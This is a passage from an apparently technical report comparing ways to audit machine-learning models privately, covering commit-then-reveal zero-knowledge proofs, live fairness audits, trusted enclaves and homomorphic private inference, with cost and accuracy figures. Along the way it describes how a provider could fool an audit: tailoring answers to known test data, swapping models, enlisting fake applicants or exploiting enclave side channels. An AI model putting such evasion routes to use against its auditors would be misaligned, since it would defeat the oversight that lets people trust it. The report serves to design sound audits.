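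Even a fully proved audit is computationally feasible for a credit model with a few dozen features, once someone adds the missing protection for the weights. A regulator that can wait a few days could use HE with spot checks to audit image networks and text classifiers of BERT's size. It could also audit one-word answers from a language model with 8 billion parameters if the provider can dedicate several GPUs. Statistical audits of long generated answers, and full proofs for anything much larger than the credit model, still take too much computation to be practical.

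## When would a simpler arrangement give the same assurance?

Most of the running time in these estimates comes from keeping the inputs encrypted, which many audits may not need. Suppose the bank publishes a commitment to its loan model before the auditor collects 400 new applications and hands them over unencrypted. The bank then runs the model and gives a zero-knowledge proof of each answer. It can see which two answers it would have to change to pass, but it can't change them because it committed to the model before seeing the applications and can't prove a false answer.

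If this is enough, an auditor can prevent tailored answers just by doing the steps in the right order. The argument assumes that the auditor can get fresh inputs for every audit and doesn't need to reuse them, and that the provider is allowed to read them and can afford the proofs.

### What commit-then-reveal guarantees

Luck and colleagues, who showed how a provider can prepare a model for audit data it already knows, give this order of steps a formal basis. Their template keeps the test data independent of the model:

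1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws inputs at random from the population that the audit is about, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those inputs.

The proof can cover the verdict alone, so the auditor doesn't have to see individual answers. Besides requiring that the commitment is binding and that the proof reveals nothing else about the model, Luck and colleagues define two properties:

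- Completeness: a model that meets the standard in the whole population passes, except with a small probability.
- Relaxed knowledge soundness: a provider that passes must hold a model that at least nearly meets the standard in the whole population, again except with a small probability.

The last property includes the word "nearly" because the auditor sees only a sample. Suppose an insurer's model is allowed to be wrong on at most 5% of claims. The auditor allows a margin of 2 percentage points and passes any model that is wrong on at most 7% of the sample. With a sample of 10,000 claims, the auditor has less than a 0.1% chance of failing a model whose true error rate is 5% or less, and less than a 0.1% chance of passing one whose true error rate is above 9%. Halving the margin to 1 point requires a sample of 40,000 claims.

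The security proof has to rule out a provider that keeps several models and picks one after seeing the data. It uses a thought experiment in which we rerun the provider with new audit sets and extract the model behind each of the provider's proofs. If two runs gave different models, the provider would have found two models that match one commitment, which is supposed to be infeasible.

The idea predates the formal definition. Luck and colleagues credit Daniel Kang and colleagues with a 2022 design in which the provider commits to its model, the client commits to its test set, and both deposit money. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't or won't prove the accuracy it claimed.

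A provider may also worry that the auditor has picked inputs to make it fail the audit. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, which lets two parties produce random numbers that neither can control. In the textbook version, each side commits to a random number, both open their commitments, and they use the sum. AudiFair generates its test data openly, presumably from such numbers, so that neither side can manipulate the data. The audit takes place before deployment and needs no real customers. However, generated applicants are useful only if they resemble the people who will apply.

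### Fresh inputs, used once

The auditor needs inputs that the provider could not have obtained or predicted before it committed. This rules out public datasets, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* also concludes.

Fresh inputs are fairly easy to get for the loan audit, because people keep applying for loans and measuring a demographic parity gap doesn't require knowing who deserved a loan. An auditor with 70,000 unused applications has enough for about ten audits of 7,012 applications each. An accuracy audit also needs a correct answer for every input, which in medicine may mean paying specialists to review each case. Expert-written questions about dangerous capabilities are even harder to replace.

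Failed audits use up inputs too, because a provider that fails can retrain and come back having already seen them. Each attempt also gives a bad model another chance to pass. At a risk of 0.1% per attempt, a provider that tried 100 times could have almost a 10% chance of getting a bad model through, so the auditor should limit attempts whichever method it uses.

Luck and colleagues name three ways to deal with the cost of fresh data: collecting more of it regularly, using secure computation to keep the audit data hidden, and auditing continuously on customers' own inputs. The second is essentially the case for private inference, because the auditor can reuse an expensive test if its data stays hidden.

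### Inputs the provider may read

Personal data do not always require a private test, because the provider already holds its customers' data. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use those data for a fairness audit:

1. The provider commits to its model and proves that it is fair on an initial dataset.
2. It answers customers in the ordinary way, while the auditor receives commitments to the queries and answers, so the provider can't rewrite them later.
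3. The auditor later picks some of the recorded queries at random, and the provider proves that the committed model gave those answers. It also proves that the gap over all the recorded answers is within the tolerance.

The provider sees nothing new, and the proofs hide the customers' data from the auditor. The number of answers to check hardly grows with the number of customers, because the chance of catching false answers depends on the share of answers that are false. *OATH* reports an average of 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. FairProof, an earlier system that certifies a different kind of fairness, needed about four minutes for a network with 130 parameters.

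*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, the peer-reviewed version of this work, gives another reason to use live data. A certificate based on a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee fairness if the customers change. But live audits find unfairness only after people have received the decisions, and the auditor can't choose unusual cases to test. The design also assumes that customers don't collude with the provider. Otherwise, a bank could enlist enough fake applicants to balance its approval rates.

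None of this helps a hospital that wants to test a company's model on its own patients' records before buying it, since the company has no right to see them. It doesn't help with hazardous questions either. An auditor might let a few of the provider's staff read the questions under strict rules, but would then have to trust the provider to keep them out of its logs and training data.

### Proofs the provider can afford

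Once the inputs are readable, the provider can prove an ordinary calculation instead of operations on ciphertexts. In *AudiFair*, a proof for 10,000 samples took 42 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per sample, and the auditor checked it in 2 seconds. The model was an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With 100 trees of depth 3 and ten features, it was about as complex as a simple credit model. In the comparable private audit, the encrypted run alone took 1.9 hours.

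Zero-knowledge audits were already affordable for some larger models two years earlier. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which works in two parts. In the first, the provider commits to its training data, uses public random numbers to set the order in which the model trains on that data, and proves every training step. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights. In the second, anyone can propose an audit function, which is a calculation on the committed data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof.

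Their cost estimates, at cloud prices, vary a great deal with the question:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does a recommender system rank an item lower than it should? (600 samples, precise to 5%) | $0.42 |
| The same question (14,979 samples, precise to 1%) | $10.59 |
| Do 1,020 training images include copyrighted work, or what is their demographic make-up? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training inputs or settings were different? | $8,456 |

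The last audit costs so much because the provider has to prove the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare it with the financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which costs $13 million on average. For a parity audit, the provider can skip the proof of training, since that proof doesn't protect against manipulated training data anyway. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture.

A proof on revealed inputs still requires an adapted model, but the changes are smaller than in a purely polynomial network. ZkAudit rounds numbers to a fixed precision and uses lookup tables for nonlinear steps, so the provider can keep activations such as ReLU. On three image datasets, its models were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the full-precision versions. The rounding rule had a larger effect: always rounding down, as an earlier system did, lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 11.3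 points compared with rounding to the nearest value. The provider therefore has to commit to the rounding rule here too.

Proving every answer becomes impractical for language models. zkLLM needed 388 seconds per proof for Llama-2-7B, so proving 7,012 one-token answers at that rate would take about a month. The provider can instead send all its answers first and then prove a random selection. If the true gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, a provider that can read all the inputs must falsify at least 36 answers, about 0.5% of the total, to pass. About 600 spot checks would therefore be enough, as in a private audit, without the weeks of encrypted computation.

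### Letting hardware act as the trusted party

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It is meant to do in hardware what the trusted third party does in the ideal audit.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe an audit that works like this:

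1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key. The provider and the auditor both check it.
3. The provider encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its test program and data.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases one overall result.
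5. A second attestation ties this result to hashes of the model, the program and the data, and goes into a public log.

Customers can later use the model inside another enclave, which won't start if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with its own attestation, so the arrangement also protects against swapping the audited model for a different one.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors and have little memory. Schnabl and colleagues therefore quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table compares the enclave version with the same quantised model outside an enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU.

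| | 4-bit, enclave | 4-bit, no enclave | 16-bit, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Most of the loss in accuracy compared with the GPU comes from quantisation. The enclave itself barely affected the scores, and the small differences between the 4-bit runs come from random sampling. An enclave can also quantise the model and attest that the smaller model came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues present this as a way to show that the smaller model's audit is a valid approximation for the original, but the attestation proves only where the smaller model came from, not that it makes the same decisions.

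In their summary, Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of the enclave at 2.2 times that of a processor without one and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems to compare the GPU with the processor without an enclave. By the prices in their table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Even so, generating 7,012 answers of 200 tokens each in the enclave would take about nine days and cost around $80, not counting the time to read the prompts. With homomorphic encryption, the same audit would take more than four years. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they haven't tested this. When they wrote, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which limited the size of the model.

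However, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In the prototype, the manufacturer is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. Anyone with the chip's signing key could forge an attestation for software that copies the weights or the test questions. Researchers have also broken enclaves through side channels, such as timing, and by tampering with memory. Because the attestation identifies the software, users can reject a version with a known flaw, but that doesn't recover secrets that have already leaked.

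Running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, since each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But it also increases the risk of a leak, because every enclave holds both sides' secrets and an attacker needs to break only one.

### The four routes compared

All four routes can stop a provider from tailoring its answers to a known audit set, though the candidate set does so only partly.

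| Route | What the provider learns | What is fixed | What the parties must trust | Feasible models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Every candidate, but not which ones count | The answers, not the model | That canaries expose false answers and the list is representative | Any model that can answer the whole list |
| Proof on revealed inputs | All the inputs, after it commits | The model | The proof system and its software | Credit models and image networks; language models of about 7 billion parameters with spot checks |
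| Enclave | The published result | The model, test program and data | The manufacturer and the enclave's software | Llama-3.1-8B in tests, including longer answers |
| Private inference on a committed model | The number of inputs, and the verdict if the auditor announces it | The model, once the proof also hides the weights | The cryptography and its software | Small credit models with a full proof; one-token answers from models of 8 billion parameters with spot checks |

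A provider that only wants to show that its credit model treats two groups alike should probably use proofs on revealed inputs. These proofs take seconds, bind the provider to a model and avoid most of the cryptography that can go wrong. If the inputs are sensitive and both sides trust the same hardware manufacturer, an enclave is much faster than private inference and can handle generated text.

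### Where only private inference fits

Private inference is the only one of the four arrangements that works when the provider won't release its weights, the auditor can't reveal its inputs or wants to reuse them, nobody can list the possible questions in advance, and the two sides can't agree on hardware to trust. If the provider did release its weights, the auditor could run the model itself.

*PrivFair* (2022), an early software library for fairness audits, addresses a similar situation. Neither the model's owner nor the auditor discloses its data, and several servers compute the fairness measure on secret shares. The paper demonstrates the library on logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, and on convolutional image networks. Both sides' data stays private only if the servers do not pool their shares.

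Private inference is probably best suited today to testing a small model on confidential records, such as when a hospital checks a company's risk score on its own patients. Such a model may have only a few dozen features, so the encrypted test takes hours rather than weeks and a full proof is feasible. The hospital can also test next year's version on the same patients.

Secret tests of language models are a harder case. A government might have a set of weapons-related questions that it can't show to a foreign company, and each side might distrust chips made in the other's country. Private inference would suit them, but it can currently handle only short answers from fairly small models. They could test most of the model's behaviour with proofs on harmless, revealed inputs and encrypt only a few dangerous questions. Even then, 20 long answers from Llama-3-8B would take days, and a much larger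 commercial model would take longer.
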